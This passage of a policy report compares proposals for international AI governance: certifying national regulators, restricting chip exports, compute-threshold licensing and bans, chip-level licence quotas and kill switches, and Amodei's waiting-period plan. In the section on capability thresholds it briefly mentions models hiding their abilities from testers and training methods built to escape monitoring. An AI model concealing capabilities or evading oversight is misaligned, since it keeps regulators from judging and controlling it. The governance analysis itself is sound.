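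Consultation therefore has a reasonable chance of correcting mistakes that a government would want to know about, such as poor security or an implausible forecast. It is much less likely to work when the government understands the danger and thinks winning the race is worth the risk. The mill at Fray Bentos could have been closed later if the river had deteriorated, but no government can recall model weights once thieves have copied them.

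## Certifying states instead of licensing companies

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body decides whether a state's own regulation of AI developers meets an agreed standard, but does not rule on individual training runs. Other states restrict trade with any state that fails. A government that would ignore an international body's advice may still comply to avoid losing foreign customers or its supply of chips.

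*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach in the most detail. Its International AI Organization would cover civilian AI, meaning all AI except what a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence.

### Who decides what

The organisation would first agree standards with national regulators and companies. Each state would then write the standards into its law and give a regulator the staff and powers to apply them. Finally, the organisation would audit each state, checking the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it.

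Trager and colleagues sketch an example standard that requires three kinds of national licence. A developer would need one for any model above a compute threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP. A company that trains with large amounts of computation would itself need a licence, and would have to show good security and a record of compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third kind, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

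The threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP looks low today. The imagined cluster of twenty thousand chips would pass it in about 35 hours, and the full run would use sixty times as much compute. Trager and colleagues expected the figure to need adjusting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that other proposals for international agreements set thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP.

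The table shows how the scheme divides the decisions, using the imagined run of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Decision | Who makes it | In the imagined run |
|---|---|---|
| What a regulator must check | The organisation, with regulators and companies | The standard covers security, planned FLOP and testing |
| Whether the state's regulation is good enough | The organisation | It certified the state before the run |
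| Whether the run may start | The state's regulator | The regulator grants the licence |
| Who examines the company | The regulator, or the organisation if the state asks | The regulator's own staff |
| How to punish an unlicensed run | The state | A fine or the loss of the company's licence |
| Whether the state keeps its certificate | The organisation | It may withdraw the certificate if the regulator ignored the standard |
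| Whether to restrict trade with an uncertified state | Each trading partner, unless certification requires it | Foreign buyers and chip exporters respond |

This division keeps foreign officials away from a developer's secrets. Trager and colleagues think an international body that examined the most advanced companies would probably spread their methods, so they want the national regulator to act as a firewall.

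Some secrets could still leak through the standards. Suppose a company discovers how to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. A threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP should then fall to $10^{23}$, but the state can't explain why without revealing the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a change without giving its technical reasons, though they admit this may persuade fewer people.

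The drawback is that the organisation evaluates the regulator, not the individual training runs. If it audited each state every three years, a company could complete about twelve 90-day runs, one after another, between audits. If one of those runs turned out to be reckless, the organisation's only penalty would be to decertify the whole country, which it would hesitate to do over one bad licence. Regulators could at least send the organisation each licensing decision as they make it.

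A certificate would mean that a state follows a sound procedure, not that the models trained there are safe, since tests can't yet establish that.

### Trade as the penalty

Certified states would refuse to import or sell AI products whose supply chains involve an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to such jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues want the import rule to cover any AI involved in developing a product, so a certified country might have to turn away a car because its designers had used a model from an uncertified state. Customs officers could not detect this by inspecting the car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on only the models themselves, and on online access to them, would be weaker but much easier to enforce.

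In the milder version, each state chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. The organisation then has only an informational power, even if its findings are expensive for the states that fail. In the stronger version, a state must restrict such trade in its own law to get a certificate. The organisation's findings then oblige its members to act, which gives it a decisional power over trade but not over training.

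Trager and colleagues favour the stronger version to discourage free-riding. Governments usually prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this version, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate. Restrictions would apply by default, and members who wanted to avoid them would have to get the rules changed.

The same feature makes the agreement fragile. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key state left, others could follow, reducing the agreement to its milder version or destroying it. Suppose the members' AI markets are worth 100 in total: 45 in country A, 20 in country B and 35 in a group of smaller countries. If A leaves, companies in B can sell to a market of 55 if B stays, or 65 if B leaves too. Once B has left, the smaller countries have a market of only 35, which gives them a strong reason to leave as well.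 Country A loses access to more than half the market at first, but it gets much of that back if the others follow.

Import and export restrictions also have to comply with trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization agreements allow measures that protect life, health or essential security, as long as they aren't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. They note that it is debatable how far these agreements apply to AI. A ban that follows an agreed international standard would probably be easier to defend than one a government devised alone.

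In a 2022 study that Trager and colleagues cite, Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely than others to achieve their aims. This supports using trade penalties. But governments may accept such penalties mainly in fields where they already agree, and frontier AI is not yet one of them.

The organisation wouldn't necessarily need a treaty, because states could apply the penalties through their own laws. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on international institutions, observes that formal treaties were easier to agree at the end of the Second World War. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the founding convention for civil aviation in about a month. Companies seem to find this approach more acceptable than an international licence. Microsoft, which sells AI in many countries, says it wants compatible national rules,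 and two of Trager's co-authors worked there.

### Denying chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes restricting chips instead of finished products. An International AI Agency would write safeguards and check whether national regimes met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. This rule is modeled on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

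Belfield's agency would go further than Trager's organisation by also monitoring companies and data centres, and it might eventually send inspectors. Belfield sees the two designs as points on a spectrum. In both, each state regulates its own developers, and any approval before a training run would come from the national regulator.

Chips are easier to control than AI products because so few companies make and buy them. Belfield thinks a register of transfers could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Many steps in chip production depend on one to three firms, while each good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The agreement would also leave most of the electronics trade alone, since only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

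A state that lost its certificate would keep the chips it already had. Belfield argues that stockpiles don't help for long, because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive. This is true of a race at the frontier, but the twenty thousand chips in the imagined cluster could still perform four runs of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP a year, and better algorithms would make each run more productive. Denying a state new chips would slow it down without stopping it from training a dangerous model.

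It would also give the state a reason to smuggle chips or build its own industry. In 2024 Belfield judged that smuggling was fairly small and that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was years, if not decades, away. The scheme depends on the second judgement, because if China can make competitive chips in quantity, the agreement would lose most of its effect there and China could supply other uncertified states.

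### Macron's condition for market access

At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, President Macron argued for a much simpler condition, that companies must accept the Paris Call's principles before they get access to markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then, dpa-AFX reported.

Macron's condition requires a company to agree to principles, while certification requires a regulator to pass an audit. A company could sign the principles, enter the market and still test its models badly. Without shared risk limits in the Paris Call, officials would also have little to measure a product against. The condition would mainly put pressure on companies that did not sign at the launch, such as Google and Meta.

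France couldn't impose the condition alone, because the EU makes most of the rules for its single market. With the EU's backing, the condition would be a serious threat. It also has an advantage over certification, because the EU could apply it directly to an American company without first finding the United States as a whole deficient.

### Aviation audits

Civil aviation has the closest working equivalent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with more than 190 member states, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic services. It publishes each state's level of compliance and can flag a "significant safety concern", but it doesn't ground aircraft.

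States with large markets impose the consequences when a country falls short of ICAO standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether other countries' regulators meet those standards, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its regulator fails. Because the FAA assesses the country's oversight rather than individual airlines, a careful airline can be barred because its home regulator is weak. The EU and China have related policies. China, for instance, recognises foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing state's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum.

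States that fail an audit also receive help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The country resolved its significant safety concern. An AI organisation would need a similar programme, because a government can't pass an audit without trained inspectors.

Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times more passengers. Better engines, navigation and training must account for much of that improvement, so the two totals can't show how much the audits contributed.

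Countries with large markets don't always wait for an audit before acting. After a Russian charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, Britain stopped all its flights to and from the Egyptian airport. A government that discovered a dangerous foreign AI model would probably also act on its own.

Foreign aircraft are easier to control than foreign AI models because an aircraft has to land, and the destination country can see it arrive and turn it away. A customer can reach a foreign AI model over the internet, and if its weights leak, the model can run on a local computer with no visible connection to the state where it was trained.

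### Lists of deficient states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created to fight money laundering, works in a similar way. It has 40 recommendations for national law and checks whether states follow them. It also uses 11 "immediate outcomes" to judge whether the laws work in practice. It puts states with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, and other governments and banks decide how to respond.

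For AI, the practical test is the more useful part, because a state could copy a model law on training licences in a month and still have nobody at its regulator who could tell whether a developer's planned FLOP was plausible. An audit of outcomes could check how many licence applications the regulator had questioned, or whether it had ever found an undeclared run.

According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with the 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They caution that money laundering is inherently hard to measure, so the figures are stronger evidence that states changed their rules than that crime fell.

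The cost of being listed is also hard to measure. A country with poor financial supervision may lose investors even if it is never listed, so comparing investment before and after the listing can exaggerate the effect. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the listing, usually from similar countries that were not listed. They would face the same problem in measuring how much AI investment a state lost by failing an audit.

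### An uncertified United States or China

Aviation audits and financial lists work best against countries that need access to someone else's market. An airline from a small country needs to land in New York or Frankfurt much more than Americans or Germans need that airline. With frontier AI, the positions are nearly reversed, because the United States and China own most of the large-scale computing power and have huge markets at home.

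A ban on American AI would hurt the countries that imposed it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that customers in certified countries pay American developers $100 billion a year for services worth $250 billion to them. A ban would cost the developers $100 billion in sales and their customers $150 billion in net benefits. If the certified countries had their own models that gave customers a net benefit of $130 billion, the customers would lose only $20 billion. A threat to ban American AI is therefore much more credible from countries with good alternatives, but few countries have them.

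Trager and colleagues rely mainly on attracting the leading states from the start. They argue that these states want safe AI and continued access to world markets, and that companies under strict rules at home want foreign rivals to face the same rules. The states with the most advanced AI industries could also have reserved seats on the organisation's board. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests beginning with "just a few major players", whose trade policies would then attract others.

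Certifying states is a reasonable plan if the United States is one of the founders. If it stays out, the organisation starts with the largest market outside it, which is the situation the cascade argument warns about. Certification works well for spreading a standard that the leading states already accept, but not for getting them to accept one.

Belfield expects China to remain outside the agreement because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and American fears of espionage. Losing a certificate would do China little harm, since the United States and its allies already refuse to sell it the most advanced chips. Belfield responds that the agreement would at least offer China a way to get these restrictions loosened by proving that it regulates its developers well.

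China probably would not believe the offer. Belfield expects the American controls to last for the foreseeable future because both parties support them. Trager and colleagues say a certificate would probably be necessary for receiving chips but not sufficient, because the existing controls also serve other purposes. China could therefore open its regulator to foreign auditors, pass, and still receive no chips. To make the offer credible, the exporting countries would have to commit in advance to letting a certified China buy a set quantity of chips, and Congress would very likely resist that.

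The chips also give America's allies some leverage over Washington. Belfield, discussing a separate plan for a joint AI project, notes that American developers depend on Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and above all Taiwanese companies, and that these countries could withhold their resources from a project that excluded them. In theory they could do the same to an uncertified United States. But Belfield considers such a break a distinctly second-best option and doubts that the East Asian allies could replace American military protection. When Washington blocked Britain's early access to new models in September 2026, British ministers lobbied to restore it, and retaliating over a failed audit would take much more boldness than that.

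Without certification, the United States would probably lose some sales and face a good deal of criticism, mostly from Europe. That might be enough to change a security rule if American companies already half-supported the change, but it would not stop a training run the White House considered vital.

### States that did not write the standard

If the strongest states are hard to punish, the penalties fall mainly on weaker ones. Belfield acknowledges that a chip agreement could be criticized, like the NPT, for unfairly dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those forbidden to have it. In 2024 Belfield named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent such limits. The FATF has a similar imbalance, since the G7 created it but its lists cover countries worldwide.

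Certification can also burden a state without frontier developers more than international licensing would. Licensing training runs doesn't affect a country where none take place, but under a chip agreement that country might need a certified regulator before it could equip a large data centre, even one that only ran other people's models.

Small countries would also pay proportionally more for regulation. Suppose an adequate regulator costs $3 million a year. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, a country's single data centre of 1,500 chips provides about $26 million of computing a year, and the regulator would cost more than 11% of that. For the imagined cluster of 20,000 chips, the same regulator would cost less than 1% of the computing's value.

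To address the cost, Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could examine companies for any state that asked, while the state kept the power to punish them. Auditors might find such a state easier to certify, and other countries might trust it more. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that people would have less confidence in an elevator if its sign said the building's owner had inspected it.

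But this service would create two classes of members. Rich states would examine their own companies, while poor ones would admit foreign inspectors because they couldn't afford a regulator and didn't want to lose their chips. The NPT has a similar division, because its inspections verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. It is hard to see why self-inspection should be good enough in the United States if it isn't in a small country.

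Trager and colleagues recommend giving non-frontier states seats on the board, which would give these countries some say over the standard. Exempting data centres that do no large training would remove much of the burden, although someone would have to check that they did none. The organisation could also publish its audits of every member, as ICAO does. A small country that lost its certificate could then at least show if a powerful country had failed on the same point but kept its certificate.

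## Powers to license, cap or forbid training runs

Certification leaves decisions about individual training runs to national regulators. The strongest mandate would let an international body decide whether a run may start, or ban all runs above a set size. Four proposals are detailed enough to show what this would involve.

The most complete of the four proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and call for states to stop all progress towards it, possibly for decades. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues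 (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", built partly into the chips themselves. The other two proposals are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

### The thresholds and two sample runs

All four use compute thresholds, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares. The figures are in FLOP, except in rows about speed.

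| Threshold | MIRI draft | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | $10^{24}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{27}$ | $10^{27}$ |
| Licence or monitoring above | $10^{22}$ | None listed | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Ban above this speed | None listed | None listed | $10^{19}$ FLOP per second | $10^{20}$ FLOP per second |
| Licence or monitoring above this speed | 16 Nvidia H100 chips | None listed | $10^{17}$ FLOP per second | $10^{18}$ FLOP per second |

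The ban at $10^{25}$ is not certain. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that figure only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny". A ban is a fair reading, because Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and the earlier one is about preventing runs above a critical size. A government would still want to know before signing whether exceeding the ceiling means a ban or closer scrutiny.

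Consider two runs of very different sizes. The first trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did in 2024 with Llama 3 70B. By the rule of thumb from the start of the report, it needs

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The second needs $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about 80 times as much, which is enough to train a model with two trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens. The imagined run of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP falls between them.

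| Run | MIRI draft | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Banned | Below the ceiling | No licence needed |
| $6 \times 10^{25}$ | Banned | Banned, or closely examined | Licence needed |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Banned | Banned, or closely examined | Licence needed |

The MIRI draft would ban even the smallest run, which uses over six times the computation it allows. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit slightly below the computation used for DeepSeek-V3 (about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP), a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The four proposals agree much more on the kind of rule than on which runs to ban, since the strictest and loosest limits differ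 by a factor of a thousand.

Limits on computing speed can matter more than limits on total computation. The imagined cluster of twenty thousand chips has a peak speed of $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second, twice the maximum in *A Narrow Path*. If that limit applies to peak speed, the company could use only ten thousand chips. At 40% of full speed, the run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would take about four years, so even a licensed company might not finish it while the model was still worth having.

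### Two signatures under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft requires permission for training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. The state, not the company, applies for permission, and before the run it must give a new Coalition Technical Body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff examine the data under supervision and can refuse the run if they don't get enough access.

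American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then both approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. A French company planning a run of $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would therefore need approval from both. France would have no vote on the Executive Council that oversees the system, because the council's only initial members are the United States and China.

The inspectors must check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The article on training sets no other standard for approval. It also doesn't require the inspectors to give reasons or answer by a deadline, so an inspector can block a run by never replying.

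Once a run is approved, the company may make small changes during training only if the technical body has accepted them in advance, and the state must supply checkpoints on request. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the body can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. But each member of the Executive Council can veto the body's decisions. The United States and China could therefore each cancel a pause on their own runs, while France would have to persuade one of them to cancel a pause on a French run.

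The article gives the company no right of appeal. A separate article on disputes lets a state complain about how another member applies the treaty. The other member must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the complaint can go to the Executive Council. Since the Council acts by consensus, the government whose inspector refused the run can block the Council from overruling the refusal.

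Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because they think no agreement can work without both countries and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. The technical body can make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. As a licensing procedure, the draft gives a third country very little protection against a refusal made for commercial or political reasons.

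### Licences for chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose licensing the chips as well. Each chip would count its own operations and stop, or slow down severely, once it had used up a quota. The operator would then apply to a central authority, either a national regulator or a treaty body, for a new licence. This could work without an internet connection, because the authority could deliver the licence on a physical device.

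If a licence let each chip perform $10^{21}$ operations, a chip in the imagined cluster would use it up in about 29 days. The company would need three batches of licences for the full run, so the authority would have two chances during training to withdraw permission by refusing the next batch.

The authority would base its decisions on "current risk levels, legal status, or compliance with AI safety protocols", and could normally renew licences automatically. It could refuse if, for example, someone had moved a chip to a prohibited country. The paper doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, describe an appeal, or specify whether the authority is national or international.

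Another drawback of a counter is that it would also count the operations chips perform to serve customers. Unless the chip can distinguish these from training, refusing a licence would shut down the company's existing products along with the new run. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version based on firmware, the basic software inside a chip, could be ready within a year. However, a skilled owner might tamper with it or forge licences, and tamper-proof hardware would take several years of research.

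*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal look more like ordinary licensing. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, both require an authority's approval before training, and both license developers or users. *A Narrow Path* also makes providers of computing power identify their customers, while Aguirre's proposal includes cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Both include kill switches that can turn chips off. An international body that controlled these switches could enforce a revoked licence without the host state's police or courts, so a government might reasonably accept licensing but refuse the switches.

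### How a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability threefold each year. If a threshold starts at $T_0$, then to keep covering models of the same ability after $t$ years it must fall to

$$T(t) = \frac{T_0}{3^{t}}$$

If the operations needed to train an equally capable model fall threefold a year, a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP would have to drop to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ after one year and $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ after two to keep covering the same capabilities. The Llama-sized run would then need a licence after five months. If the threshold stayed at $10^{25}$ FLOP, developers could reproduce the model from the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP run without a licence after about 3.6 years. The threefold estimate is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because the same point would arrive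 after 5.6 years if the operations needed fell twofold a year and after 2.4 years if they fell fivefold.

Progress can also be sudden. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving in compute. A comparable discovery would cut the imagined run to about $8.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, below the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path*. A committee that reviewed the threshold once a year might not notice for months.

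The MIRI draft would therefore also ban or control research on more efficient training, better AI chips and training methods designed to escape monitoring, but it would leave applications such as medical diagnosis alone. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue, probably correctly, that a cap on computation alone would let abilities keep growing through better algorithms. The drawback is that the treaty would restrict university research and published papers, which a rule about data centres would mostly not affect.

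Without such a ban, the threshold has to keep falling, so the rule covers more companies each year and unlicensed runs become smaller and easier to hide.

### Later training and scattered training

A single compute threshold also works badly when developers train a model in stages. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly released weights, so no treaty could stop people from using them. The MIRI draft instead bans further training of existing models that uses more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. That limit is less than 0.2% of the computation used in the imagined run.

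*A Narrow Path* would instead require a licence for modifications of any size that increase a model's abilities. This targets the danger more directly, but someone has to decide beforehand whether a modification will have that effect.

A treaty also needs precise rules for counting computation. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts, but the developer may train on only a few. By the earlier rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, generation uses about 20 operations per parameter for every six used in training. A rule that counted only the training step would miss more than three-quarters of the computation.

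Chips can perform more operations per second if each number has fewer digits, so developers could claim that these simpler operations should count for less. The MIRI draft addresses this loophole by using either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher. However, its definitions have no rule for adding up successive rounds of training. A developer could argue that ten rounds of $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP each comply with the ban on training above $10^{23}$ FLOP, although each round would still need approval because it exceeds $10^{22}$ FLOP.

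Developers can also split a training run across sites. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that they could train large models across separate groups of chips with comparable results and about a hundredth of the usual communication between groups. If a company performed $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at each of five data centres in different countries, no site would reach $10^{25}$, but the run would total $4 \times 10^{25}$.

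The threshold should therefore apply to the total computation that contributed to the finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a method for measuring this, in which secure processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result so that an auditor can add up the total. The method depends on hardware that still needs years of research. In the meantime, a treaty could at least make one state, such as the one where the company is headquartered, responsible for applying on behalf of all five sites.

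### Thresholds based on ability

Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability threshold, which applies once a model shows a particular ability in tests, but they chose a computation threshold because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

A compute threshold can hold up a large but harmless weather model and miss a small model trained to break into networks. A capability threshold targets the hacking ability itself, but it catches the small model only if testers look for hacking and the model doesn't hide its ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger because they can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

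Regulators could use tests rather than guesswork to adjust the compute threshold. Testers would give new models a broad set of tasks, and if a model matched an earlier score with less computation, regulators would lower the threshold. For example, if a developer needed only $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a score that had previously taken $10^{25}$, the threshold could fall by the same proportion. This is a sensible approach, though it would give developers a reason to keep efficient methods secret.

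NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Dario Amodei suggested a system of checkpoints in his September 2026 essay. Once a model reached a defined level of ability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing or deploying it. As a treaty rule, this would probably work best alongside a compute threshold. Developers would have to apply for a license if a run's planned FLOP exceeded the threshold, and a dangerous test result would stop the run.

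### The power to move a threshold

If thresholds have to change, someone must have the power to change them. When a vote on a threshold binds states, it determines which training runs may go ahead, even if it looks like a technical matter.

A treaty with 60 members might ban training above $10^{26}$ FLOP and let a simple majority revise the limit. If 31 governments voted to lower it to $5 \times 10^{25}$, they would ban any run between the two figures as effectively as if they had refused it a licence. The state where the company operates might have voted against the change, and its parliament would have ratified the old limit. The 31 governments might have no large runs of their own to lose. A vote to raise the limit would be just as consequential, since it would permit runs that a worried minority thought the treaty had ruled out.

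If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a compute limit left unchanged for two years permits models that would have needed nine times as much computation when the states agreed on it. If lowering the limit requires unanimity, any member can therefore weaken the treaty by blocking a reduction.

Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block that approval. Thirty days is a third of the imagined run, but the articles on thresholds have no rule for a run that inspectors have already approved. The Council can also amend the whole treaty by consensus, without a vote of the other members, so those members would be accepting in advance whatever limits the United States and China agree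 on.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular reviews by an expert panel and powers for regulators to act quickly. They cite the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's compute threshold without a new law. EU members accept this within a union that has a parliament and a court, which a new AI body would lack.

States could keep more control by writing the formula into the treaty, so that they consent once to a threshold that falls on a fixed schedule. But if the threshold fell threefold each year while training efficiency only doubled, after three years the threshold would be more than three times stricter than intended. A better compromise might let the body adjust the schedule within a narrow range and require new consent from states for larger changes.

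### Amodei's outline for a national law

The MIRI draft restricts training but lets companies keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up work towards superintelligence much on their own. That judgement already looks out of date. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems.

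Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to regulate the use of AI to build better AI. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. Lotz (2026) covered the essay for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He proposes American legislation rather than a treaty.

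Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that Amodei wants the government to be able to halt advanced AI development temporarily.

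The most specific proposal would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, Freedom Bunker reports. Researchers would use the time to study the model and improve security. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new frontier models, except for safety research. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait longer if its safety or security work is not far enough along, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

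This is weaker than a licence to train. During the wait, a company could still start a run with the help of its older models, and the run would continue unless the agency used its power to halt it. But a national agency that received risk assessments before training and could block unsafe models would have most of what it needs to issue licences. The largest runs could then require a second approval from an international body, which would review the agency's decision and reasons. Foreign inspectors would therefore not need to read the company's code, which they would have to do under the MIRI draft.

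As with a standstill, developers who must wait could lose ground to rivals who don't. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new generation of American models added 90 days of delay, that lead would disappear after two to four generations. The loss would be smaller if older models could do much of the work in the meantime.

Amodei wants to slow China down as well, and he has asked Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Tighter controls may protect the lead, but they make a joint licensing system harder to negotiate, because China would have to accept limits on its training set by countries that were trying to deny it chips. He has separately called for global coordination that includes China, with safeguards against secret cheating.

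Other critics find the plan too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Another objection is that such rules may benefit the companies they regulate. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. Sacks thought the resulting regulation was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's AI safety law for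 companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Amodei's latest proposals came a year after Sacks made his accusation and drew a similar response. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that established companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but had not discussed how to control the officials who could switch it off.

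How much a licence would burden small companies depends mostly on the threshold. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, with chips running at 40% of full speed, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about $14 million in computing time, which few start-ups spend on one run. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, where the MIRI draft begins to require permission, a run costs about $14,000, which many start-ups and university laboratories can afford. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against the MIRI draft than against *A Narrow Path*, and it grows stronger if regulators lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

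Amodei's waiting period might even help competitors. If it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's internal rule does, the leading company would have to wait while its competitors caught up. The capture argument is more convincing when applied to the tests and safety thresholds, because the companies with the most expertise will probably help to write them. Publishing the criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and letting applicants appeal to a court would limit the harm from capture.

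Governments could also capture an international licensing process. Under the MIRI draft, an American or Chinese inspector could refuse the French company's run to protect a company in the inspector's own country.

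## International bodies that already grant permits

A licensing body for AI training would have some precedents. Companies need approval from the International Seabed Authority to explore the deep seabed, and rich countries needed other governments' agreement under the Montreal Protocol to keep producing methyl bromide, a banned pesticide, for their farmers. The International Narcotics Control Board checks how much morphine each country plans to use. The most ambitious scheme, the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for nuclear energy, was never adopted.

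### A monopoly for atomic energy

In March 1946 a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, completed the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, shaped most of it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

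The report sorted nuclear activities by danger. It proposed that a new Atomic Development Authority carry out the dangerous ones itself: mining uranium and thorium, producing material for bombs, and researching explosives. No government or company could get a licence to run a plutonium plant, for example, however secure the plant was. Licences would be available for safe activities, such as running small research reactors and producing radioactive tracers for medicine.

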